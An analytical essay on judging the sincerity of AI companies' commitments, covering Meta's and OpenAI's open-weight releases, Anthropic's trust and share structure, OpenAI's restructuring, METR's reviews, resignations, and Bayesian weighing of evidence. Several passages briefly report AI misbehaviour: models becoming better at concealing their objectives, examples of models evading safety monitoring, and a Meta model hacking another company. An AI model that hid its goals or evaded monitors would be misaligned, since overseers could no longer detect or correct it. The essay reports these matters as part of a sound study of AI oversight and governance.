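| October 15, 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open, with conditions |

In the 2024 letter (excerpted in LWN's *Zuckerberg*), Zuckerberg argued that open source would ensure that power "isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also wrote that "Releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), because Meta didn't depend on selling access to its models. Llama 3.1 was close to the best models of its day, and opening it was decent evidence that he believed his argument, though by his own account Meta sacrificed little by doing so.

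The 2025 hedge comes from Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, where Zuckerberg attributed it to "novel safety concerns". He had similarly told an interviewer in April 2024 that Meta might keep a model closed if its abilities changed qualitatively. But on an earnings call the day he published the hedge, he also wondered whether sharing very large models mainly helped competitors.

Muse Spark, the first Meta model without open weights, ranked among the top five on an outside index, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta offered only selected partners a private preview, which Fortune (2026) called even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. *Life After Llama* reports that developers who had built on Llama were worried. By the next version, Meta was selling access at lower prices than its rivals, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Openness had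 cost Meta little in 2024, when it was not selling access to its models, but now it was selling access and had stopped opening its best models.

In August 2026 Meta promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the release would come in the coming weeks, and it took a little over nine. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is the promised model. But Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in the meantime, and three days before the open release it launched the Muse Wonder series, which it offers through its paid services (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026).

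Meta kept its promise, but only after the model was no longer its best. Safety work could explain the delay, since Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training for the open version, which takes time. But a company protecting its lead would also have waited until it had something better to sell. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese models that were already free to download, so the release gave Meta's rivals little they couldn't get elsewhere.

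If half of sincere companies and 85% of opportunistic ones would have opened the older model and kept the best one closed, the likelihood ratio is 0.59. An observer who initially saw a 30% chance that Meta sincerely believes the most powerful AI should be open would then lower it to 20%. The record fits much better with the more modest position that Meta should open some good models when it can afford to.

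Zuckerberg's August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, is compatible with the modest position. He wants to distribute superintelligence widely, but free access to Meta's own app would count as wide distribution and leave Meta in control of the model. He may also be right about openness but unlikely to deliver it, which is the view in the title of Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026). Opening Muse Wonder while it still ranks among the best models would be strong evidence against that view.

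### OpenAI and xAI

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. It made publishing a goal but didn't promise to release every model. Within a month, Sutskever privately wrote to Musk and others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued it.

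The email supports both the sincere and the opportunistic reading of OpenAI. Sutskever was worried about unscrupulous people building dangerous AI, and OpenAI had no product to protect at the time, so the safety concern was probably real. But he also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. The public promise was attracting researchers while the people who made it expected to retreat from it.

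In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of harm. This fits well with a safety motive. OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, giving revenue from selling access as its first reason and easier control of misuse as another. In 2023 it withheld technical details of GPT-4, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

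The models were becoming more valuable and more dangerous at the same time, so we can't tell the two motives apart by timing. Sutskever's comments are better evidence. In a 2023 interview with The Verge, which Fortune (2023) quotes, he called OpenAI's earlier openness "wrong" and predicted that everyone would come to see open-sourcing AI as unwise. He also said that competition was, for the moment, a more pressing reason for secrecy than safety.

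In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's open model had shaken the stock market, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI announced an open-weight model in March, delayed it in June, and did so again in July for more safety tests. On August 5 it released two models under a permissive license. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger commercial model that it kept closed. It doesn't seem to have opened anything close to its best models since. In October 2026, Lambert called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin".

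**xAI** kept its first promise quickly. Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, partly for closing its models. On March 11 he said that xAI would open its model Grok that week, and it did so on March 17. The release supported his lawsuit, and xAI gave up little by making it, since Grok trailed GPT-4.

In February 2025 Musk said xAI would open each version of Grok once the next was fully out, and he expected to open Grok 2 within a few months. xAI released the Grok 2 weights in August, after it had already launched Grok 4. Grok 3 was therefore also due for release under his rule, but Musk said that would take about six more months. Even on that schedule, Grok 3 would be a year old when it opened. Because the rule never requires xAI to open its newest model, following it is weak evidence of a belief in openness, and the delays make that evidence weaker.

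### Openness as a way into the market

A newcomer can use open weights to win customers who would never have tried its paid service. Mistral became known for freely licensed models in 2023 and began selling a closed one in early 2024. That July it let people download a larger model but required a paid license for commercial use, as Slashdot's *What Is the Future of Open Source AI?* noted. By December 2026 its newest large model, Mistral Large 4, was also available with open weights. Because Mistral has mixed open and closed releases for most of its history, a customer would be unwise to assume that its next model will be open.

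Chinese developers have given away more. Lambert counted over 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western ones before October's releases. The best of them have become valuable. In Amazon's (2026) figures, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on the coding test DeepSWE, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 71.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2. But on a test of scientific work it scored 35.7, far behind Astra's 67.9.

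Moonshot is therefore giving away a model that can compete with the leaders at some tasks, which Meta has not done since 2024. Moonshot also has unusually good commercial reasons to do so, because foreign customers who don't want to send data to a Chinese company can run an open model on their own machines. Lambert reports that some prominent open developers now use license terms to claim a share of the revenue when other companies sell access to their models. If those terms get stricter as Chinese models improve, openness will look more like a way of entering the market than a principle.

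Amazon released Ergo, the first open-weight model it developed itself, on December 1, 2026. On coding tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo scored 65.4, against 85.3 for Opus 5.5. Amazon gave up little by opening a model that far behind, and it can profit when people use Ergo. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon sells access to the model through its cloud service and offers a mode on its own chips that is about five times as fast. Amazon's stated reason for the release, that customers want control over their AI, is commercial, so it gives us no claim of principle to test.

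### Safety as a reason for closing a model

There is a serious case for withholding the weights of dangerous models, because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards through further training, and the developer can't withdraw the copies if it later discovers a problem. Meta argued that releasing Llama 2 would improve safety because a wide community of developers would find and fix flaws faster than one company could. Both arguments may be right about different models, since extra scrutiny is more likely to justify release when the worst possible misuse is mild.

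A company can profit from keeping a valuable model closed, so outsiders need evidence that danger is the real reason. The company could state beforehand which abilities would make a model too dangerous to open, then open the models below that threshold even when selling access to them would be profitable. OpenAI partly met this standard in 2025. It trained a copy of the larger model in its release to be as harmful as possible, found that the copy stayed below the "High" risk threshold the company had already set, and released the original. But it keeps other models closed without showing that each one exceeds the threshold.

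It is also good evidence of sincerity when a company gives outside researchers access to a closed model and lets them publish what they find. A company worried about misuse has no reason to hide its safety results from people who could check them. It should restrict dangerous abilities for paying customers too, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with Mythos.

The safety reason for keeping a model closed also gets weaker once an equally capable model is free to download. On AutomationBench-AA, an independently run test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 73.3, compared with 47.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 45.6 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Keeping those two older models closed probably does little to stop people from misusing AI for that sort of work. The test doesn't measure help with biological weapons, where the two closed models may still be more dangerous, and their weights may contain commercial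 secrets. Safety alone probably doesn't explain why Anthropic keeps Opus 4.8 closed, though doing so breaks no commitment because Anthropic never promised open weights.

Meta says that Muse Spark Open met its safety framework's thresholds for release. To show that it is keeping Muse Wonder closed because the model is dangerous, Meta would have to publish results that put Wonder over those thresholds. According to Axios, Zuckerberg has promised that an independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. If the board publishes its reasons, outsiders will find it easier to tell whether Meta is withholding a model for safety or commercial reasons.

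### How politics changed the price of openness

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "leading open models founded on American values" and left the choice to release them with developers. It presented American open models as a way to compete with China, so companies now risked little politically by releasing them. Meta qualified its commitment to openness a week later. Political pressure can't explain a retreat that began just as the government started to praise openness, so commercial value and safety are better explanations. OpenAI released its open models two weeks after the plan, but had announced them in March.

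Security worries made the politics harder in 2026. Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what capable models could do to computer networks. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after Meta's own model had hacked another company. Much of the suspicion fell on Chinese developers. The administration vowed to stop them from copying American models through distillation, and OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for help against the practice, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Anthropic opposed a ban on open models but wanted safety testing for all models, according to a headline listed in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*.

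Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign open models and asked for lower barriers for American ones. Opening a model carried more political risk than it had a year earlier, which makes Muse Spark Open slightly better evidence of sincerity. The risk was still modest, because Meta could present the release as an American response to China.

He also defended distillation. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that he called it important to protect the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe". That principle would help a company trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Two months later, Meta's license for Muse Spark Open extended its conditions to the model's outputs. Lambert says this leaves it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs.

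## Commitments that are hard to reverse, and employees' conduct

Meta's promised board for approving release criteria will constrain the company only if Zuckerberg can't replace members who withhold approval. Any promise is harder to break once someone outside management can enforce it. The table ranks seven ways to set up outside enforcement, starting with the easiest for a company to undo.

| Device | Who can undo it | Main weakness |
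|---|---|---|
| Board policy | The board, whenever it likes | Breaking it costs only embarrassment |
| Invited outside auditors | The company, by ending their access | They can criticize but not stop anything |
| Charter and public benefit status | The directors and a majority of shareholder votes | The public can't sue to enforce it |
| Trust with power over the board | Whoever the trust agreement allows, often a large majority of shareholders | Trustees may not use their power |
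| Agreement with a state attorney general | The company and the attorney general together | A later attorney general may be more lenient |
| Statute | The legislature, or Congress through preemption | Fines may be small |
| Liability for deceptive claims | Nobody, once the company has made the claim | The company can stop making claims |

Public benefit status constrains a company less than its name suggests. In Delaware, a public benefit corporation's directors must balance shareholders' returns, a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, but the law doesn't say how much weight to give each. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes the form as allowing directors to pursue all three. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they must hold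 at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth.

### Anthropic's trust and its share filing

Anthropic added a trust because it wanted a firmer commitment. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company who would choose a growing share of its board, and eventually most of it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust under an agreement Anthropic hadn't published.

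The agreement was still secret in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of them had been empty since a director resigned in May. With three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, the trust had no majority in practice, and Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break a tie.

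Anthropic's October share filing gave the founders most of the remaining power. A single new share gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of any director the trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the filing, quoted in Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' share lapses once that company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a takeover, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

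In May, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) described a "kill switch" that let a large majority of Anthropic's investors dismiss its guardians. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would change the usual account of who can undo it. If so, the trust is well protected against people who buy shares on the stock market but poorly against the founders, whose promises it is supposed to guard.

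The founders' control can still help a sincere company keep an expensive promise, but nothing in the arrangement makes the founders keep it. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. Each founder therefore owns roughly 1.4%, and the seven together own about 10%. If they gave up $1 billion of the company's profit for safety, other shareholders would bear about $900 million of the loss and couldn't vote the founders out.

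Founder control is also weak evidence of sincerity because founders like it for ordinary reasons. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. The trust is much rarer, and the founders chose to create it. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Keeping that pledge would reduce what they personally gain from cutting corners.

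The trustees can't order a pause. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy, so they act mainly through the directors they pick. In October the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, an astrophysicist and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. Both may be excellent directors, but they would depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model was dangerous.

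The filing contains at least one admission about safety that doesn't help sell shares. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that the company warns its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Even if the warning is only a legal precaution, it is useful to anyone relying on a safety framework, because the framework's promises depend on those measurements.

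### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI had less freedom to design its structure. Because it began as a nonprofit, it could reorganize its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025 only if the attorneys general of California and Delaware didn't object. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, and its safety committee can veto safety-related decisions, as Gioino (2026) describes in *Harvard Law*. Under terms that the attorneys general published, directors deciding safety questions must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI must also give advance notice of major changes to its governance.

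OpenAI's terms with the attorneys general are formally stronger than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because OpenAI can't drop them without a public official's agreement. But they are weaker evidence of sincerity, since OpenAI accepted them in return for a restructuring it badly wanted. For an outsider who only wants to know whether a safeguard will last, the attorneys general matter more than either company's motives.

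Jesse Fried, who co-wrote the "kill switch" paper, doubts that the safeguard is as independent as it looks. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the board of the business, so the Foundation, the committee's parent, would mostly be supervising itself. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made a share listing difficult, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Such a request would be good evidence of how much OpenAI valued the conditions. Fried sees little significance in OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement, since the agreement still requires attention to safety.

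Critics usually worry that mission guardians will do too little when money is at stake, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much and defeat their own purpose. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would stop sales by the company's Israeli licensee. After a long dispute, Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream.

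Fried and Reiter put OpenAI's firing of Altman in the same category. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave in. The comparison is imperfect because Toner testified that the directors fired him over concerns about honesty and candor, so it isn't clear that they were trying to make OpenAI safer. But the episode shows that legal control can fail within days if the staff refuse to work for whoever holds it. The employees were loyal to Altman but also had a financial motive, since many were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion.

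### The price of breaking a published promise

Until 2026, an American developer that ignored its own safety framework usually broke no law. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids materially false statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue at Anthropic's July run rate. A lawsuit would probably hurt a company more than the fine, because it could force the company to hand over internal documents that customers and shareholders would then read.

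The law makes a developer's framework enforceable, but the developer can still weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement at least prevents the unannounced edits that a register keeper has to look for.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against deceptive claims under its general consumer protection powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over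 alleged violations of a 2012 order about its privacy promises.

Companies may respond to penalties for broken promises by promising less. Suppose a company gains trust worth $50 million by making a safety promise. A sincere company thinks there is a 10% chance it will break the promise, perhaps because of a technical failure, while an opportunistic one puts the chance at 60%. Each makes the promise only if its expected penalty is less than $50 million.

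| Penalty for a breach | Expected penalty, sincere company | Expected penalty, opportunistic company | Who promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $600,000 | Both |
| $200 million | $20 million | $120 million | Only the sincere company |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $600 million | Neither |

A moderate penalty for breaking a promise makes the promise informative, but a very large one deters even sincere companies from making it. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by requiring every large developer to publish a framework, though a developer can still fill it with vague language. Anthropic's legally required framework contains less than its voluntary policy, as this reasoning predicts, but Anthropic may also have written only what the law required and left the rest in the voluntary policy.

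A regulator that punishes candor creates the same incentive. In a filing quoted by Lansing, Anthropic warns that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to justify closer scrutiny than "less transparent competitors" receive. The FTC's inquiry may be ordinary consumer protection after a summer of serious incidents, but it comes from an administration that has fought Anthropic all year. A company that expects political enforcement has an honest reason to publish less. Outsiders should therefore be slower than in 2024 to treat a shorter safety report as a sign of opportunism.

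### Letting METR in

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against what the developer intends. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published its assessment of that argument on October 20.

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

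Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had indeed been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's conclusion may therefore have been right for reasons that will no longer apply as its models improve.

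The public couldn't check one of the most important findings. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. There may be good security reasons for hiding examples of how models evade monitoring. But a careful reader of the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and could find this out only because Anthropic had let a critic see what it left out.

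Anthropic then gave METR more access. On October 15 it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and that the company could not veto their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether the redactions mattered.

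The November finding is better evidence in Anthropic's favor than the October one, because it came ten days after the company publicly filed to sell shares, when criticism could have deterred investors. A company interested only in the share price would have preferred to give METR its new access after the sale. But both reviews supported Anthropic's main conclusion, so neither was as damaging as a finding of high risk would have been. Anthropic also wasn't alone in giving METR access, since Google, Meta and OpenAI joined it in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

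In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The argument about authority is right, and it is why invited auditors rank so low in the table of devices. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight, since it has produced criticism that Anthropic could have avoided.

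A more independent auditor would still face two problems that Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*: nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make the kind of standardized claims an auditor could verify. Because METR has to judge whether an argument is persuasive, rather than compare a bank balance with the books as an accountant can, other experts need to see as much of the evidence as possible.

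### The 20% promise

Employees know things an auditor may not think to ask about, such as whether a safety team received the computing power its employer promised. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

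OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing it had secured by July 2023, which was much less than a fifth of everything it would use over the next four years. If it had secured 100 units by then and went on to use an average of 100 units a year, the team's 20 units would be only 5% of the 400 units used. The promise also had no yearly schedule or public accounting, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI was keeping it.

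Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

This is among the clearest cases of a company gaining recruits and praise for a commitment and then not supplying what it promised. ChatGPT's success had made chips scarcer than anyone had planned for, which is precisely when a promise to reserve them is useful. OpenAI instead broke up the team that was supposed to receive them, though it could say that it still had three years to deliver and that other teams took over the work.

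### Reading resignations

Someone who resigns gives up pay and unvested shares, and may lose friends. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, also refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after Vox reported on it, and he kept the shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he believed what he said about OpenAI. The agreement means that outsiders had been wrong to take other former employees' silence as contentment.

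People who lose an argument over chips or strategy may sincerely but wrongly conclude that the company has abandoned safety, when it has only rejected their version of it. Some also go to rivals. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving, as a safety researcher would if he thought Anthropic took the work more seriously, but the move also gave him a professional interest in Anthropic looking better than his former employer.

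The resignations of 2026 had different causes. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions there. Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March over its Pentagon contract, saying surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. Her complaint supports the view that OpenAI took over Anthropic's work too quickly, because she was specific and had seen the company from the inside. Sharma's letter is harder to use as evidence because he named no broken promise.

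Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and called for a pause in development. His resignation counts less against the company's sincerity than it might seem to, because he objected to what the whole industry was doing and Amodei publicly endorsed his concerns. Amodei risked little by endorsing them, however. Lansing notes that Anthropic already had a draft share filing that described the same dangers, so it could hardly have denied them. The departure of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, is even harder to interpret, since people with his experience have many attractive offers.

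A company that never hired people to work on catastrophic risks won't have any of them resign in protest. Counting resignations therefore makes OpenAI and Anthropic look worse than companies with smaller safety teams. The employees who stay are also a selected group. Some stay because they are satisfied, and others because their shares are about to become valuable or because they think they can do more good inside.

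Suppose that in a given year, the head of safety would resign and publicly accuse the company of breaking a promise at 10% of sincere companies and 30% of opportunistic ones. The likelihood ratio for sincerity is then one third, so such a resignation would lower an observer's estimate that the company is sincere from 30% to about 13%. If the head of safety resigned without giving a reason, the two percentages might be 20% and 25%, and the estimate would fall only to 26%. These numbers are invented to illustrate that most of the information in a resignation comes from a specific accusation that somebody else can check.

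### Employees' donations

Political donations reveal disagreement among employees who haven't left. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores and groups supporting him while the company's president, Greg Brockman, was backing the network that opposed Bores. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, gave to the same side as their leaders.

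The OpenAI donations are good evidence that those employees wanted AI safety laws. They spent their own money, and donors' names are usually public, so their president could see who was opposing him. If the laws reduced OpenAI's profits, their shares would lose value. The donations by Anthropic's staff are weaker evidence, because an employee who agrees with the chief executive's politics risks nothing at work by showing it. People who share those politics are also more likely to join Anthropic.

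These gifts suggest that OpenAI would face resistance from people it can't easily replace if it tried to abandon its safety commitments entirely. That resistance would weaken if those employees left, or if OpenAI needed them less because its models did more of the research. The gifts don't show what most of OpenAI's staff think, because large donors are a small and unusually rich part of any workforce. They also don't make the company's own position more sincere.

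## Reaching a judgement and how it goes wrong

An outsider deciding whether to rely on a company usually has several pieces of conflicting evidence. Bayes' rule combines them by multiplying the starting odds that the company is sincere by the likelihood ratio of each piece.

### A worked example

Northmere, a fictional AI company, says the law should require independent experts to test every powerful model before release. An observer starts with odds of 1 to 2 that Northmere is sincere, based on how companies in other industries have treated voluntary pledges.

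| What Northmere does | Sincere companies that would do it | Opportunistic companies that would do it | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | – | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Pledges to support compulsory testing while the government favors it | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Testifies for compulsory testing after a hostile government takes office | 80% | 20% | 4 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
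| Drops its own costly promise to give outside testers 30 days with each model | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Northmere broke a promise, but the estimate of its sincerity still rose overall because its testimony was stronger evidence for sincerity than the broken promise was against it.

The answer depends heavily on the guess that only 20% of opportunistic companies would have testified. If 40% would have, the testimony's ratio is 2, the final odds are 1 to 2, and the observer's estimate returns to 33%. If only 10% would have, the ratio is 8 and the final estimate is 67%. Someone who would sign a contract with Northmere at 60% but not at 40% should first find out more about how likely opportunistic companies were to testify.

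An observer can improve the guess by asking what kind of opportunist Northmere might be. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017), a guide to weighing evidence about single political events, advises comparing an explanation with specific rivals instead of with "anything else". In its example, a suspect's glove at a crime scene is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other candidate is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other candidate is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. Suppose that half of opportunistic companies want publicity, and 20% of those would testify before a hostile government. The other half want rules that burden smaller rivals, and 60% of those would testify. The average is 40%, so the ratio falls from 4 to 2. An observer who still uses 4 is assuming that few companies like Northmere want to burden their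 rivals.

The starting odds are also open to dispute. Fairfield and Charman suggest reporting ratios so that readers can apply them to their own starting odds. Northmere's three ratios multiply to 2, so a skeptic who began at 10% would move to 18%, and an admirer who began at 70% would move to 82%. They would still disagree about Northmere but agree that the evidence slightly favors it.

Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels. A ratio of 4 is about 6 decibels, and they suggest treating evidence as decisive at about 30, which is a ratio of 1,000. The highest ratio that seemed reasonable for any real AI company's conduct was 5, for Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Outsiders should therefore expect to reach estimates like 40% or 70%, and should distrust anyone who offers 99%. Fairfield and Charman also warn that numbers like these are partly arbitrary.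 The numbers are mainly useful for showing two people exactly where they disagree.

### Evidence that overlaps

Each ratio must account for the evidence already counted. Suppose that a month after the testimony, Northmere's chief executive gives a speech making the same argument. A company that has already testified will almost certainly give such a speech, whatever its motives. If 95% of sincere companies and 90% of opportunistic ones would give it, the ratio is 1.06, and the observer's estimate rises only from 67% to 68%. Taken alone, the speech might also deserve a ratio of 4, but multiplying by 4 again would raise the estimate to 89%.

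*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found in experiments that many participants counted repeated information twice, so their beliefs swung too far. Most had the mathematical skill to avoid the mistake, and drawing their attention to the independent signals behind the repetition had large effects on their beliefs. An observer can keep track of independent signals by writing down which decision or document each piece of evidence came from, so that ten articles about one leaked memo become one entry.

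Two sources can overlap even if they seem unconnected. Fairfield and Charman imagine an interview that repeats a story from a newspaper article published seven months earlier. The interview can't have influenced the article, but the interviewee may have read it. An employee who tells a reporter that a company is neglecting safety may likewise be repeating something they read in a newsletter.

The observer can check the judgement by going through the evidence in a different order. If the answer changes, one of the ratios is wrong.

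### One position at a time

Northmere's 50% applies only to compulsory testing, and research on people gives a reason for this restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* describes Gilbert Harman and John Doris's argument that psychology experiments fail to show that most people have broad virtues, such as honesty in every kind of situation. Harman and Doris still accepted that narrow traits are common, so a person may behave reliably whenever the same situation recurs.

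Companies are probably even less uniform. In one week in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but refused to drop its limits on military use, so a single score for its character would have misled anyone relying on either commitment.

Evidence therefore counts only if it bears on the position. Northmere's broken promise counts because it was about outside testing, whereas a broken promise to release open weights would have a ratio close to 1.

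### Seven errors

| Error | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Counting gross cost as net cost | The estimate lists losses but no gains | Fill in both sides of the ledger |
| Reading a changed belief as bad faith | No reason the company gave could have changed the verdict | Ask what it gained, how quickly it changed and how often it has changed before |
| Reading luck or weakness as virtue | The company never had a profitable chance to behave worse | Look for a time when it did |
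| Judging only famous promises | Every promise in the sample came from a headline | List all the promises made by a certain date, then trace each one |
| Trusting observers who have a stake | The source gains if people believe the claim | Ask whether the source would say the same if it were false, and look for documents |
| Ignoring companies that promised nothing | The quietest company looks best | Compare precautions as well as promises |
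| Missing staged costs | The sacrifice is easy to publicize and easy to undo | Look for costs the company didn't advertise |

**Gross cost.** Suppose Northmere truthfully says that outside testing costs it $40 million a year. If its banking customers would insist on $30 million of that testing anyway, its position costs it only $10 million a year. Many opportunistic companies would pay that much for a good reputation, so an observer who used the $40 million figure would set the ratio too high.

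**Changed beliefs.** People are quick to see hypocrisy when a leader changes a moral position. Fritz's *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* summarizes 15 studies by Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, including some about business leaders. In 11 of them, participants rated leaders who had dropped a moral position as significantly more hypocritical. In most cases, even participants who agreed with the new position gave such ratings. Fritz objects that the participants lacked the clues people normally use, such as what the leader stood to gain. He also suggests considering what kind of reason the leader gives. Someone who opposed a practice as immoral and now accepts it because it saves money may never have held the moral view.

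Fritz treats a very quick change of position as suspicious because moral convictions usually change slowly. Speed is a less reliable sign for AI companies, since a serious incident can give a sincere company good reason to change its position within days. Some companies also reverse a position because they are unable to carry it out. Chen, Hang and colleagues, in *Corporate Social (Ir) responsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy*, argue that people use their beliefs about a company's motive to distinguish hypocrisy from a failure caused by a lack of ability or resources.

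An observer can conclude that a company reversed a commitment in good faith and still rely less on its next promise. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written five weeks after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. He thanks the company for admitting the change in advance, but argues that it should still be accountable for the broken promise, even if breaking it was right.

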